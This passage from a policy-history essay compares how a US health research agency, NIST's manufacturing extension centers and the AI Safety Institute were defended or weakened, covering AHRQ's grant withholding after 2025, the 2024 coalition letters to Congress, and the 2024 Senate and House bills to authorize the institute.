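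Surgeons objected even before the guideline appeared. The North American Spine Society, their professional body, set up a committee to attack the review. The New Republic's *The North American Spine Society Has A Track Record* recounts a 1994 letter to the journal *Spine* in which the committee criticized the review's methods and worried that insurers or regulators would use it to restrict fusion operations. The committee also accused the agency of wasting public money. Neil Kahanovitz, a back surgeon from Virginia, founded the Center for Patient Advocacy, which lobbied against the whole agency. A company that made screws for fusion operations sued to block the guideline.

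The timing helped the surgeons, because Republicans had just won the House for the first time in 40 years and wanted to shrink the government. In 1995 the House moved to end the agency's funding. Legislators with no position on back pain treatment could vote for this to save money, while the surgeons saw it as a way to protect their income and professional judgment.

The agency "narrowly escaped being eliminated," according to *AHCPR and the changing politics of health services research* (Gray, Gusmano and Collins, 2003). Congress kept it but cut its budget. Its most committed defenders were health services researchers, a small profession that few voters had heard of. The paper examines why their field struggles for money when the government spends vast sums on basic biomedical research. Part of the reason is probably that people with a disease will lobby for research on a cure, while someone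 who avoids a useless operation because of a guideline may never learn that the guideline existed.

The agency then stopped writing guidelines. It paid outside centers to review the evidence on treatments and left the recommendations to medical societies, insurers and others. In 1999 Congress reauthorized it with overwhelming support and renamed it the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, dropping the word "policy" from its title. AHRQ (2000), a notice to researchers, gave the agency's mission as improving the quality, appropriateness and effectiveness of health services, a goal that surgeons could not easily object to.

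The medical agency had survived by giving up part of its mission, which satisfied its opponents. The Tennessee Valley Authority, in Selznick's account, also gave up part of its mission, but did so to win supporters. The medical agency's bargain worked well in its own terms. The agency supported research for another 25 years, including work that helped hospitals prevent infections, and no later attack came as close to closing it until 2025.

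### Money that Congress votes and an agency does not spend

In 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services, the agency's parent, laid off the people who administered its grants, and the agency began awarding fewer. Congress disapproved and kept up the funding, appropriating $345 million for fiscal year 2026. By late July, according to Allen's *Trump Has Quietly Throttled an Agency* (2026), the agency had spent less than $15 million of that on grants and had not made a new grant in more than a year. About three quarters of its staff had resigned or lost their jobs since Trump took office. Roll Call's *HHS research agency ends funding for dozens of health studies* (2026), published earlier in July, said the agency had spent none of its 2026 money. The two accounts differ by only a few percent of the budget.

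In mid-July the agency told researchers that it would stop funding projects already under way. The professional association AcademyHealth counted at least 67 canceled grants within days and more than 150 by September, when it reported the figure in *AHRQ Funding Questions, Preventive Care, and the Evidence Needed* (2026). A department spokesperson objected to the word "terminated," arguing that the agency was declining to continue the grants and that the law requires the director to decide whether each continuation serves the government's interest. In its letters, the agency also said that it wanted money for new priorities, including antibiotic resistance, but it dropped a trial of better antibiotic use in 40 hospitals.

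The Government Accountability Office (GAO) ruled on 7 October 2026 that the department had broken the law by withholding the agency's grant money for the previous fiscal year, 2025. The reasoning in GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services* shows how far an appropriation protects an agency:

1. Congress had given the agency its research money as a lump sum, so officials could choose which projects to support.
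2. Congressional committees had written instructions about the money in their reports, but these did not bind the agency, because the law itself did not incorporate them.
3. This freedom to choose did not include a freedom to leave the money unspent. Under the Impoundment Control Act of 1974, a president who wants to withhold an appropriation must send Congress a special message and may do so only in limited circumstances.
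4. The department sent no such message. It dismissed the people who handled grants, and the money then went unspent, which GAO counted as a deliberate withholding and not an ordinary delay.

The verdict clearly favored the agency's supporters, but it came a year after the end of the fiscal year in question. It did not bring back the grant managers or the research staff who had lost their jobs on delayed projects in the meantime. Researchers and their allies are also suing over the money. In late October, the head of AcademyHealth complained that nobody would say how the agency was spending its appropriation, according to the association's *Unanswered Questions Remain About AHRQ Funding and Grantmaking* (2026).

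The agency's supporters still do well in Congress. In November 2026 the Senate Appropriations Committee proposed giving it about $330 million for the coming year and told it to keep adequate staff and a working grant program. AcademyHealth had lobbied for these instructions, but concedes in *Senate Appropriations Bill Supports AHRQ and USPSTF* (2026) that many of them are not binding, and wants Congress to write them into the law itself. In 1995 the agency's opponents were in the House, and its supporters could save it by winning a vote. Its present opponents run the department it belongs to and have not needed Congress to agree with them.

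### Manufacturing centers in every state

The Hollings Manufacturing Extension Partnership helps small and medium-sized manufacturers cut costs, adopt new equipment and find suppliers. NIST manages it and pays part of the cost, while universities, state agencies and other organizations run its 51 centers, one for each state and one for Puerto Rico. Congress authorized the program in 1988, in the trade law that gave NIST its present name, and renewed it in 2022. Its federal funding has been about $175 million a year, an average of $3.4 million per center.

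Presidents have repeatedly proposed ending that funding, but Congress has provided it every year. *Trump Administration Moves to Gut Program That Helps Small Manufacturers* reports that in his first term Trump wanted the centers to rely on fees and other non-federal money. One argument for this is that a firm that profits from advice can pay for it. Defenders reply that very small manufacturers seldom hire consultants. They also cite a study by Summit Consulting and the Upjohn Institute, which estimated a return of more than 17 to 1 on the federal money for 2023. Such estimates depend heavily on assumptions about what the firms would have done without help.

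In 2025 the Commerce Department tried to end support for the centers without needing Congress to change its mind. NIST supports the centers through contracts that expire on different dates. Ten expired at the end of March, and on 1 April NIST sent those centers short letters saying that it would not renew them. The remaining contracts were due to expire in four batches between July 2025 and March 2026, according to IndustryWeek's *Manufacturing Extension Partnerships Face Uncertain Future as Trump Pulls Funding*. The department could therefore have ended NIST's support for every center within a year by not renewing the contracts.

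The sums were small by Washington's standards. *Key manufacturing resource in Maine could lose all federal funding* (2025) reported that Maine's center stood to lose $1.16 million a year. But the center's president, Jim Fay, could point out that Trump was imposing tariffs to bring manufacturing back to the United States while his Commerce Department cut off help for manufacturers. The program's defenders could appeal to an aim the administration already had.

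Supporters responded quickly. Democrats on the House Science Committee protested on 2 April, in *Science Committee Members Blast Trump Administration for its Attack on American Manufacturing* (2025). Representative Sarah McBride of Delaware organized a letter against the cuts, and senators wrote to the department asking why it was refusing to spend money Congress had already provided for the year. Manufacturers and their trade groups also condemned the decision.

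The expiry dates had also produced a politically awkward list of states: Delaware, Hawaii, Iowa, Kansas, Maine, Mississippi, Nevada, New Mexico, North Dakota and Wyoming. Half of them had two Republican senators. Susan Collins of Maine chaired the Senate Appropriations Committee, and Jerry Moran of Kansas chaired the subcommittee that writes the Commerce Department's budget. The department had started a dispute in the home states of the two senators whose goodwill it most needed, though we do not know what either said to it in private.

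Within three weeks NIST changed course. IndustryWeek's *Manufacturing Extension Partnerships Regain Funding, for Now* quotes a spokesman's statement that, after "further review and consideration", NIST would renew the ten centers' funding. Adams (2025) noted in *Commerce Reverses Funding Cuts for 10 Manufacturing Extension Partnership Centers* that the renewal ran only to the end of the fiscal year. McBride called it a "major win" but warned that it guaranteed just six months of support. Manufacturing Dive reported that more than 40 other centers still did not know whether the department would renew their contracts.

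The department still wanted to change the program, and in June 2025 it described a "revamp" in documents about renewing the centers' funding. Congress pushed back through its spending bills for fiscal year 2026. The House and Senate bills each included $175 million for the program, and a letter on the Senate Commerce Committee's website quotes a Senate report that forbade using the money to plan for fewer centers. The report also said that any revamp would need approval from the Senate's appropriators, though similar instructions had not protected the medical agency.

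By July 2026 the program's supporters were still seeking firmer protection. *Defend American Manufacturing Act* (2026), a bill summary from the office of Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, describes "severe operational disruption" since the previous spring and says Secretary Lutnick had publicly called the program obsolete. The program's defenders had stopped a sudden closure, but a center that learns about its funding a few months at a time will struggle to keep experienced staff or promise a manufacturer a two-year project.

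### Why the defenses had different results

| | Bureau of Standards, 1953 | Medical agency, 1995–1999 | Medical agency, since 2025 | Manufacturing centers, since 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Existence** | Never in doubt | Narrowly saved | Continues | Continues |
| **Resources** | Lost 2,000 weapons staff | Smaller budget | Money voted but mostly unspent on grants; three quarters of staff gone | Restored to ten centers for six months, then uncertain |
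| **Mission** | Later gave up product testing | Gave up guidelines | Most research support stopped | Same services, with a revamp planned |
| **Independence** | Director restored, but old reports stayed locked away | Reviewed evidence without making recommendations | Department chose which projects to drop | Not at issue |

All three agencies had a statute, so a statute cannot explain why some did better than others. The statutes kept the agencies in existence and gave Congress a reason to fund them every year, but did not oblige a secretary to keep a particular director, employ grant managers or renew a contract. The Bureau's law did help in 1953, because it had created the Visiting Committee, which gave outside scientists a formal right to advise the Secretary. They used that right to press him to keep Astin.

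The defenders of all three agencies cared strongly, at least once the threat was clear. They differed more in what they could withhold. Weeks needed scientists to build missiles and sit on his committees, and they could refuse. The medical agency's researchers are tied to it mainly because it pays them, and refusing its grants would give the department what it wanted. The manufacturing centers had no such leverage, but they were backed by senators who controlled their department's budget.

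Geographic spread, which Rourke counted among a constituency's strengths, clearly helped the centers, but it is less clear that spread is enough. The medical agency's canceled grants were in Pennsylvania, Georgia, Minnesota and many other states, and this has not saved them. Legislators hear from people who can see what they would lose. A factory owner in Maine knows which center helped her and can name it to her senator, but a hospital patient who avoids an infection does not know which agency to thank.

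The supporters also wanted different things from their agencies. Small manufacturers want advice, and the centers' work rarely produces a finding that an official would want to hide. Their campaign is therefore weak evidence of whether supporters will defend an agency that publishes unwelcome results. The Bureau of Standards and the medical agency did publish such results, about a powder and an operation, and the people who sold them fought back. Both agencies survived with strong support, but both later stopped making the kind of judgment that had provoked the fight. The AI institute's tests are also judgments of particular companies' products, and some of those companies are among its supporters.

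## The 2024 letters to Congress

The institute's supporters sent Congress three large joint letters in 2024. They asked for money in April and for a law in July and October. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a nonprofit that lobbies on AI policy, helped organize all three. It worked with the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association for technology companies, on the July and October letters.

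| | April | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Date** | 23 April | 29 July | 21 October, released the next day |
| **Organizers** | ARI, BSA (a software trade association), the Center for AI Safety, the Federation of American Scientists and Public Knowledge | ARI and ITI | ITI and ARI |
| **Addressees** | Leaders of the House and Senate appropriations committees and of the subcommittees that fund the Commerce Department | Maria Cantwell and Ted Cruz of Senate Commerce; Frank Lucas and Zoe Lofgren of House Science | Mike Johnson, Hakeem Jeffries, Chuck Schumer and Mitch McConnell, the party leaders in both chambers |
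| **Signers** | 88, later about 100 | 49 | 66 |
| **Request** | Give NIST the full $47.7 million increase it wanted for AI research, standards and testing | Make it a priority to authorize the institute within NIST | Agree on a final bill to authorize and fund the institute before the Congress ended in early January |

### Money for NIST

The April request covered all of NIST's AI work, including the institute. The Federation of American Scientists (2024) and the other signers welcomed the $10 million that Congress had just provided to set up the institute, which Young, Heinrich and colleagues had requested in the Senate. But the same spending law had cut NIST's overall budget by more than 10 percent, and many of its buildings were in such poor repair that researchers had to work around the damage.

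Support came from groups with very different interests in AI policy. The American Civil Liberties Union and Public Citizen, a consumer group, signed alongside Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to the military. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, also signed. *Leading Technology Advocacy Organizations Urge Congress to Support NIST Funding Request* (Gastfriend, 2024) gives a longer list of signers that also includes Meta, Nasdaq and three investment firms.

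The organizers already emphasized different parts of NIST's work. In the announcement, BSA's chief executive, Victoria Espinel, praised NIST's risk management framework and did not mention the institute, while Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, singled out the institute. The signers also described NIST's request as money to "safeguard, regulate, and promote AI", although NIST is not a regulator. The word "regulate" may just have been careless drafting. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) and a smaller group left it out when they made the same request a year later.

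### The July letter's business case

The July letter reached the leaders of the Senate Commerce Committee on 29 July 2024, two days before the committee was due to consider a bill authorizing the institute. The list of signers has 49 names, though the Federation of American Scientists counted 50. Gastfriend (2024), in *Leading Tech Advocacy and Industry Groups Call on Congress*, announced "more than 45".

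The signers wrote that many businesses that do not yet use AI see its potential but hold back, partly because they worry about what could go wrong. They argued that voluntary standards would reassure these businesses, especially firms outside the technology industry that cannot develop their own tests. In their view, AI developers know best which guidelines are practical and should help write them, as the institute's consortium allows. They wrote that a statute would ensure that companies of all sizes "continue to have a voice", and that without such an institute the United States might lose its lead to countries that were already working on their own definitions and tests.

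The signers pointed out that NIST "does not possess regulatory authority" and has long worked well with the private sector. They meant this as a reason to support the institute, since a legislator who dislikes regulation could vote for it without creating a regulator.

The signers did not include catastrophic risk among their reasons for supporting the institute. They mentioned safety, and they listed red-teaming and capability evaluations among the subjects of the institute's new guidelines. But they did not mention biological weapons, large cyberattacks or loss of control over AI systems, the dangers that had led several of them to take an interest in the institute.

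The signers' business case supports NIST's standards work in general better than it supports a separate body for AI safety. To show that businesses were holding back, they cited a survey in which about half of small businesses named data privacy as a barrier to using AI, and about half named uncertainty over regulation. Testing the most capable models for dangerous abilities would do little about either. Their example of a successful voluntary standard was the Privacy Framework, which NIST produced without a special institute.

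A business case probably suited the addressees. Cruz and Lucas were Republicans, and COSSA's *Congressional Leaders Seek Clarity and Commitment in NIST AI Safety Research Funding* reports that Lucas and Lofgren had already questioned how the institute would distribute research money and whether AI safety research was rigorous enough. A letter about catastrophe might have revived those doubts or put off some of the companies.

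The bill's sponsors publicized the letter on the day it arrived, in the Senate Commerce Committee press release *Tech Leaders, AI Innovators Underscore Importance of AI Safety Institute*. The release also announced two new cosponsors, one from each party.

### Testing and a deadline in October

By October, committees in both chambers had approved bills to authorize the institute, and the organizers wanted the party leaders to settle the differences between the bills. The letter from ITI and ARI (2024) is shorter than July's, and its signers relied mostly on international competition. Other governments were setting up AI safety institutes, and the signers argued that the United States could lead that effort "or risk letting other countries write the rules". They mentioned national security only in general terms. They dropped July's discussion of firms that were slow to adopt AI and its reassurance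 about regulatory authority, and they again did not mention catastrophic risk.

The October signers were more specific about the institute's work, asking Congress to authorize and fund a body focused on research and on "pre-deployment testing and evaluation of the resilience and safety of AI systems". In July they had praised guidelines but had not mentioned testing before release. Between the two letters, NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. This probably explains the change, because signers could now ask Congress to protect an arrangement that two leading developers had already accepted.

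This wording matters for judging what the signers later lost. An office that wrote voluntary standards with companies' help but never looked for dangerous abilities in AI models would have met nearly all the aims in the July letter, but not the October request.

Two weeks before the election, the organizers argued that a statute would protect the institute whoever was president. The October signers promised "much needed certainty" about NIST's role, but the letter itself tactfully did not mention the election. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Tech Industry and Safety Groups Push for AI Safety Institute*, ITI's president, Jason Oxman, urged Congress to authorize the institute permanently, and ARI's president, Brad Carson, called this an "easy, bipartisan step". The Center for AI Policy, which signed both letters, warned more bluntly that the department could change or close the institute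 on its own.

The organizers were right that a statute would help protect the institute's existence, but a statute does much less to protect funding and staff, as the medical research agency's losses since 2025 show.

### Who signed and who never did

Twenty-eight organizations that had not signed the July letter signed the October one. Anthropic and Google were the most important, because with them the list included most of the leading American AI developers. The other new signatories included chipmakers (AMD, Intel, Micron, GlobalFoundries and Samsung's American arm), military contractors (Lockheed Martin and General Dynamics Information Technology), and four more trade associations. Elon Musk's xAI signed none of the three letters.

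Eleven organizations that signed the July letter did not sign the October one, among them the Future of Life Institute, the Free Software Foundation and the main professional society for AI researchers. Companies, including investment firms, rose from 20 of the 49 signers to 38 of the 66. The civil-liberties groups American Civil Liberties Union, Public Citizen, Fight for the Future and Center for Democracy & Technology had all supported more money for NIST in April, but none signed a letter calling for a statute.

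An organization that did not sign a letter did not necessarily object to it. Cisco, Intel, GitHub, Hugging Face and Hewlett Packard Enterprise signed the April and October letters but not the July one, perhaps because the July letter was put together in a hurry. Anthropic did not sign the April or July letters, although it had been campaigning for more NIST funding since at least 2023. The Future of Life Institute did not sign the October letter but signed another in November asking Congress to pass the same bills.

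Only about 30 of the more than 200 founding members of the institute's consortium, which NIST (2024) listed that February, signed the July letter. Apple, Nvidia, Adobe, Databricks and Qualcomm belonged to the consortium but signed neither of the letters asking for a statute. Neither did its large banks, including JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America, Citigroup and Wells Fargo. Some of these firms may have been content to let a trade association sign. Others may have wanted a say in the institute's guidelines without caring much whether it had a statute.

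SV Angel and A.Capital, both investors in start-ups, signed all three letters, while Andreessen Horowitz, a much larger investor, signed none. The Senate Commerce Committee's *List of Supporting Organizations of Sen. Cruz's AI Framework* names Andreessen Horowitz as a backer of a later proposal to let AI companies apply for exemptions from federal rules. It also names ITI, Meta, Microsoft and three other October signers, so supporting the institute evidently did not commit them to a stricter approach to AI.

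The country's biggest business lobby also did not endorse the bills to authorize the institute. The day before the July committee meeting, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) told Senate Commerce which of the committee's bills it supported, and the bill to authorize the institute was not among them. In September it asked the House Science Committee to approve two AI bills and again did not mention the one for the institute. It did not oppose either authorization bill in these letters, but an undecided Republican could learn from them that American business as a whole was not asking for the institute.

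### What the trade associations wanted

The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), which represents nearly 400 companies, signed a joint letter in October and sent Congress its own letter a week later. SIIA's *Congressional AI Priorities in the 118th Congress* (2024) is franker than either joint letter. SIIA wanted a federal body to be the main contact for frontier developers and to coordinate advice from national security agencies. It also wanted to "preempt state legislation" because it feared that California and other states would otherwise pass laws creating "onerous regulations and liability risk".

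The institute issues voluntary guidance and cannot override state law, so the association presumably meant that a visible federal effort would make state legislators less inclined to act. It similarly cited the institute in opposing a bill on export controls for AI models, asking Congress to give the institute time to develop "a more nuanced approach". In both cases, the institute was useful to the association partly because it gave legislators a reason to wait.

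The App Association's letter, *ACT* (2024), backed the full $47.7 million but urged Congress not to turn NIST into a "quasi-regulator". The association represents small software companies and signed none of the three joint letters. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that signed all three, welcomed the institute in its *Letter in Support of the "The Future of AI Innovation Act"* (2024) as part of a bill that also provided for public datasets, research with allies and a study of barriers to innovation.

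### What the AI developers wanted

Anthropic had explained its interest before the institute existed. In *An AI Policy Tool for Today* (2023), the company asked Congress to raise NIST's spending on AI by $15 million and called the ability to measure AI systems "both an enabler and a prerequisite to effective regulation". On this view, government has to learn how to test models before it can write sensible rules based on the tests. Anthropic also expected independent testing to increase public trust and create a market for certifying AI systems, which would suit a company that wanted to sell itself as safe.

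OpenAI endorsed the Senate bill within days of signing the July letter. According to IT Brief New Zealand, Anna Makanju, the company's vice president of global affairs, said it had consistently supported the institute's mission of leading government efforts to make sure frontier systems are developed and deployed safely. In *OpenAI Backs Three Key Senate AI Bills*, McKay suspected that OpenAI might also be hoping to build trust and avoid stricter laws, or to shape rules that favor established companies. McKay had no direct evidence for either motive, but both would be ordinary reasons for a company to support a voluntary program.

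The developers also stood to gain a single point of contact in Washington. Without one, a company with a new model might have to explain it separately to the Commerce Department, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies. The Center for AI Policy notes that an October 2024 presidential memorandum on national security made the institute the government's main contact for voluntary testing.

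### Firms that use AI, and universities

The July signers said the institute was particularly important to companies outside the technology industry, but very few such companies signed. The clearest examples in July were the National Retail Federation and Nielsen, which measures media audiences. Schneider Electric and the job-search company Indeed joined in October. A retailer might well benefit from a standard test of whether a customer-service chatbot is reliable, but the benefit is small and uncertain, and the retailer would get it whether or not it lobbied.

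Universities and their research centers account for ten of the 88 original signatures in April, five in July and four in October. Duke, Johns Hopkins and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology signed only the request for funding. The universities did not give separate reasons, so we can only guess at their motives from the likely benefits. Extra funding for NIST could pay for research, and the Senate bill promised testbeds, datasets and international collaborations that academics could use. Most of these benefits did not depend on the institute having its own statute.

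### What the safety groups wanted

The Center for AI Policy, which lobbied for protection against catastrophic risks, was "thrilled" that the Senate bill included testing for biological, cyber and nuclear threats. But in the *CAIP Statement on the Release of the Future of AI Innovation Act* (2024), the group's director, Jason Green-Lowe, objected that the bill relied entirely on voluntary standards. He argued that if companies could ignore best practices, some would cut corners to get their products to market first. Three months later, the group signed a letter that presented NIST's lack of regulatory power as one of its attractions.

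That was a reasonable compromise. A voluntary institute would at least employ people who knew how to test models, and a later Congress could give it more power. But it meant the safety groups helped build public support for the institute on grounds that were not their own.

*Coalition Urges Congress to Pass Responsible AI Legislation Before Year End* describes a further letter, which the Center for AI Policy organized in November to support the institute bills and several others. It warned of terrorism, bioweapons and AI agents that act against people's wishes. About a dozen signed, including the Software & Information Industry Association but no AI companies. The letter went out late and covered more bills, so we cannot attribute the small number of signers to the warnings alone. Still, it suggests why ARI and ITI left such warnings out.

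### One request and several purposes

The organizations that signed the July and October letters agreed that NIST was the right home for the work, that government and industry should do it together, that the United States should lead the world in AI standards, and that Congress should provide a legal basis. They disagreed about the institute's purpose. Some of the trade associations hoped it would make further laws unnecessary, or at least keep the states from passing any, while Anthropic and the Center for AI Policy hoped it would make better laws possible.

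A young institute can serve both purposes because it has published too little for anyone to act on. The disagreement would start to matter if the institute found something dangerous in a model. A safety group would then want Congress to require a fix, while the association that signed the same letter would probably argue that the voluntary system was working. The disagreement would also matter if a new administration kept the voluntary standards but dropped the search for dangers, because only some of the signers would lose what they wanted.

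This constituency clearly had size, one of the four qualities Rourke looked for. It also had the variety that Carpenter thought valuable, with members as different as Palantir and Public Knowledge. But the institute had not had time to earn the sort of reputation that Carpenter's agencies relied on. When the July letter went out, the institute was less than nine months old and had not yet announced a testing agreement, so its supporters were mostly backing what they hoped it would become.

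The signatories also felt less strongly about the institute than the number of names suggests. Carson did call authorizing it the most important AI policy Congress could pass that year. The Software & Information Industry Association put it first on its list of bills, but the list had 19 entries. Signing the joint letters did not commit anyone to do more if Congress failed to act.

The coalition's main weakness was that the institute had no earmarked projects in members' home districts. Legislators do care about NIST's budget when the money goes to their constituents. Axios' *Congress stuffs NIST's budget with hundreds of millions in earmarks* (2024) found that members had put $303 million into the agency's 2024 budget for projects in their own districts, about thirty times what Congress provided for the institute. The institute's sponsors were interested in AI policy or in other parts of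 the bill. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Young, Hickenlooper, Blackburn Introduce Bill*, Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, one of the bill's first Republican sponsors, praised the work it would bring to Oak Ridge National Laboratory in her state and did not mention the institute. If the institute closed, no member of Congress would have to explain the loss of a local center to constituents.

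ARI kept asking Congress to fund NIST's AI work after 2024. The May 2025 letter asked for the same $47.7 million as the April 2024 letter, but it had 24 signers instead of 88, and Anthropic was the only frontier developer among them. In April 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 25 others asked for more money for NIST and the institute, and no frontier developer signed. ARI may have invited fewer companies or given them less time. But Amazon, Microsoft, IBM and OpenAI had signed all three 2024 letters, and none of them signed in 2025 or 2026.

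## The 2024 bills to put the institute into law

Members of Congress wrote two main bills to establish the institute by statute. Maria Cantwell, the Washington Democrat who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, and Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, introduced the Future of AI Innovation Act in the Senate on 18 April 2024, with John Hickenlooper and Marsha Blackburn. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the AI Advancement and Reliability Act in the House on 9 September, with Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and the two leaders of the House Science Committee, Frank Lucas and Zoe Lofgren. Both bills passed committee by voice vote, but neither reached a vote of the full House or Senate.

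The wording of a statute would have determined how far it kept the Commerce Department from changing or closing the institute, and the sponsors cut a good deal from the Senate bill before the committee approved it.

### The Senate bill, before and after July

As introduced, the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* would have given the Under Secretary of Commerce who runs NIST a year to establish an "Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute". The Under Secretary would have appointed and directly supervised its director. The institute would have regularly evaluated what AI models can do, with red-teaming where the director thought it appropriate. Companies could also have volunteered their foundation models (large models that developers can adapt to many tasks) for a testing program under the director. Officials could have published the findings for a general audience.

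In July Cantwell and Young replaced this text. The new version gave NIST only 90 days to set up the institute, but it narrowed the institute's mission to helping companies and agencies develop voluntary best practices for assessing AI systems. The institute would still have assessed systems itself, using public information and whatever companies chose to provide, but its job on red-teaming would have been "supporting" the work. The sponsors also removed the institute's duties to help agencies track harm from AI and to write guidelines on privacy and other rights.

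The new text also dropped the post of director, apparently in haste. A later section still forbids "the Director of the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute" from using the Energy Department's money, although the bill no longer creates that post.

Both versions put most of the work on catastrophic risks into a separate program of testbeds, whose staff would have prioritized dangers such as autonomous cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear threats. Under the new text, NIST and the Energy Department would have run this program jointly, including the voluntary tests of foundation models, and it would have ended after seven years. The new text dropped the provision for public reports on those tests. It also added a clause that would have let companies decide which of the material they gave the institute was confidential. That material would have been exempt from the Freedom of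 Information Act, and only the company and the institute could have seen it.

### The House bill drops "safety" from the name

The House bill, the *AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024*, left "safety" out of the name of its proposed Center for AI Advancement and Reliability nearly nine months before Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick removed the word from the institute's name. The bill's text still included "safety", usually at the end of a list that began with reliability, robustness, resilience and security.

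The center kept its focus on safety under the new name. The *FAIIA/AIARA Comparison Table* (2024), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, judged the House bill's mission more safety-focused than the Senate bill's. It preferred the Senate's name because it matched those of similar bodies abroad, and it found the Senate's list of testing tasks more specific.

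| | Senate bill, as approved by committee | House bill, as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| **Name** | Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute | Center for AI Advancement and Reliability |
| **Main duty** | Help companies and agencies develop voluntary best practices for assessing AI | Advance the measurement of AI reliability, robustness, resilience, security and safety |
| **Leader** | Not specified | The head of NIST, or someone that official designates |
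| **Money authorized** | No sum for the institute | $10 million for fiscal year 2025 |
| **Limits** | No new enforcement power; companies may keep what they share confidential | No new enforcement power; no agency may use what a company shares to regulate that company |
| **End date** | None for the institute; seven years for the testing program | Six years after enactment |

The House bill's limit on regulators was unusually strong because it applied to federal, state, local and Tribal agencies. If a developer gave the center records showing that its model could help someone make a pathogen, a state regulator could not have used those records to restrict the model, though it could have acted on evidence from another source. The Future of Life Institute called this "highly risky". A company might reply that it would never volunteer such records if regulators could use them against it, and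 that the center would then learn less.

The Future of Life Institute also complained that the Senate bill would allow only 30 staff and the House bill 15, but it seems to have misread them. Both figures refer to NIST's authority to hire technical experts outside the normal process, and neither bill capped the institute's ordinary staff. The Senate bill would have raised the number of such experts from 15 to 30 and extended the authority to the end of 2035. According to the Congressional Budget Office's summary in LegiStorm's *AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024* (2024), the House bill would have extended it from 2027 to 2029.

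The House Science Committee amended the bill and approved it on 11 September, two days after its introduction. The committee passed nine AI bills at that meeting, according to Tech Policy Press. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024) lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among the bill's endorsers, along with the Center for AI Policy and Americans for Responsible Innovation, so both developers and safety groups had accepted a center without "safety" in its name. AIP's *AI Advancement and Reliability Act* lists eight Democratic and three Republican cosponsors. The bill got no further than the committee.

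### Senator Cruz's amendments

The Senate bill met more difficulty in committee. The law firm DLA Piper (2024) reports that the Commerce Committee scheduled the bill for a markup in May but then withdrew it. At a markup, members amend a bill and vote on it. By late July the committee had postponed the markup several times. Ted Cruz of Texas, the committee's senior Republican, had filed dozens of amendments, and an industry source told Axios (2024) that these could take hours that other senators did not want to spend.

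One amendment, from Cruz, would have replaced the whole bill with a ten-year moratorium on the AI regulations in Biden's executive order, the White House's "AI Bill of Rights" or anything similar. It would also have required Congress to approve any major AI rule from the Commerce Department. No other senator supported the amendment.

Cruz did better with narrower amendments when the committee finally met on 31 July. The most controversial would have required the president to forbid federal agencies to promote any of 13 ideas. Several concerned race and sex in general, such as the idea that the United States is fundamentally racist, and others concerned AI. Agencies could not have encouraged developers to design systems "in an equitable way" to prevent disparate impacts, or recommended checking for such impacts before releasing a system. Disparate impacts are outcomes that fall more heavily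 on one group even when a system applies the same rule to everyone.

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a data scientist at Brown University, thought the amendment would destroy Cantwell's bill and gut Biden's executive order, according to IT Brew (2024). His claim about the bill seems exaggerated, since the institute could have tested models for cyberattack skills without addressing equity. But the amended bill protected work on catastrophic risk by restricting work on discrimination, which was a problem for anyone who cared about both.

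Another Cruz amendment would have required temporary fellows, who work for an agency without being government employees, to certify that they would not perform core government functions. Inspectors general would have checked every year who was paying the fellows. Senator Ted Budd of North Carolina added a provision barring China from joining the bill's international standards alliances until it met its trade commitments. Young added a provision for a nonprofit foundation to raise private money for NIST.

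The committee passed the bill with these additions by voice vote (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). Nobody counts a voice vote, so we do not know how many members opposed the bill. At the same meeting, the committee voted 19 to 7 to pass another AI bill, which would create a national research computing resource. This suggests that some senators were willing to go on record against an AI bill, though nobody insisted on a count for the institute.

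### The opponents' reasons

Cruz said he saw the institute bill and others like it as an extension of the Biden administration's approach to regulation. That fairly described the institute's origins, and a senator who disliked Biden's order had no reason to make one of its products permanent. Cruz could also point out that some supporters, such as Anthropic, saw NIST's work as a step toward regulation.

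The argument is weaker as an objection to the text of the bills. Both bills denied NIST any new enforcement power, and the House bill would have made some regulation harder. Young told Axios (2024) in December that nobody had ever "offered a substantive objection" to the policy. He presumably did not count Cruz's complaint, which was more about who had started the institute and what it might lead to than about the tests.

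Some Republicans also worried about who would influence the institute. A senior Senate Republican aide told Axios in July that large technology companies had captured Biden's AI policy, and pointed to former industry employees in government. Cruz's amendment on fellows fits this concern. The concern had some basis, since the bills gave companies a formal role in advising the institute, and the letters supporting the institute came largely from companies it would test.

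Late in 2024, Cruz also asked the attorney general to investigate whether foreign groups had lobbied on AI without registering as foreign agents. The Senate Commerce Committee publicized his letter in *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024). He singled out the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British nonprofit. Coulter reported for Reuters that Cruz wrote of foreigners trying to impose "radical regulations" on American companies, and cited an April memorandum of understanding between the United States and Britain. Cruz gave no evidence in the letter that a foreign group had written either institute bill, and the bills contained no such regulations. But the letter does show that he distrusted the institute's international work, which its supporters considered one of its strengths.

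The opposition that mattered came from a few senators, and no outside group appears to have campaigned publicly against either bill. The American Spectator's *Chuck Schumer Is Dead Wrong on AI* (2024) argued against Schumer's year-end push to regulate AI and quoted House Speaker Mike Johnson's wish to "resist overregulating", but it was mainly about pricing software. Even the free-market R Street Institute welcomed the Senate bill, in *Future of AI Innovation Act Improves Responsible AI Innovation*.

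### The defense bill and the end of the Congress

The Senate committee advanced the ten bills just before the August recess of an election year. Within two weeks, Mintz, a law firm that follows AI policy, judged in *Senate Commerce Committee Advances 10 AI Bills* (2024) that none of them was likely to pass in the time left. Their best chance was to be added to a larger bill that Congress had to pass.

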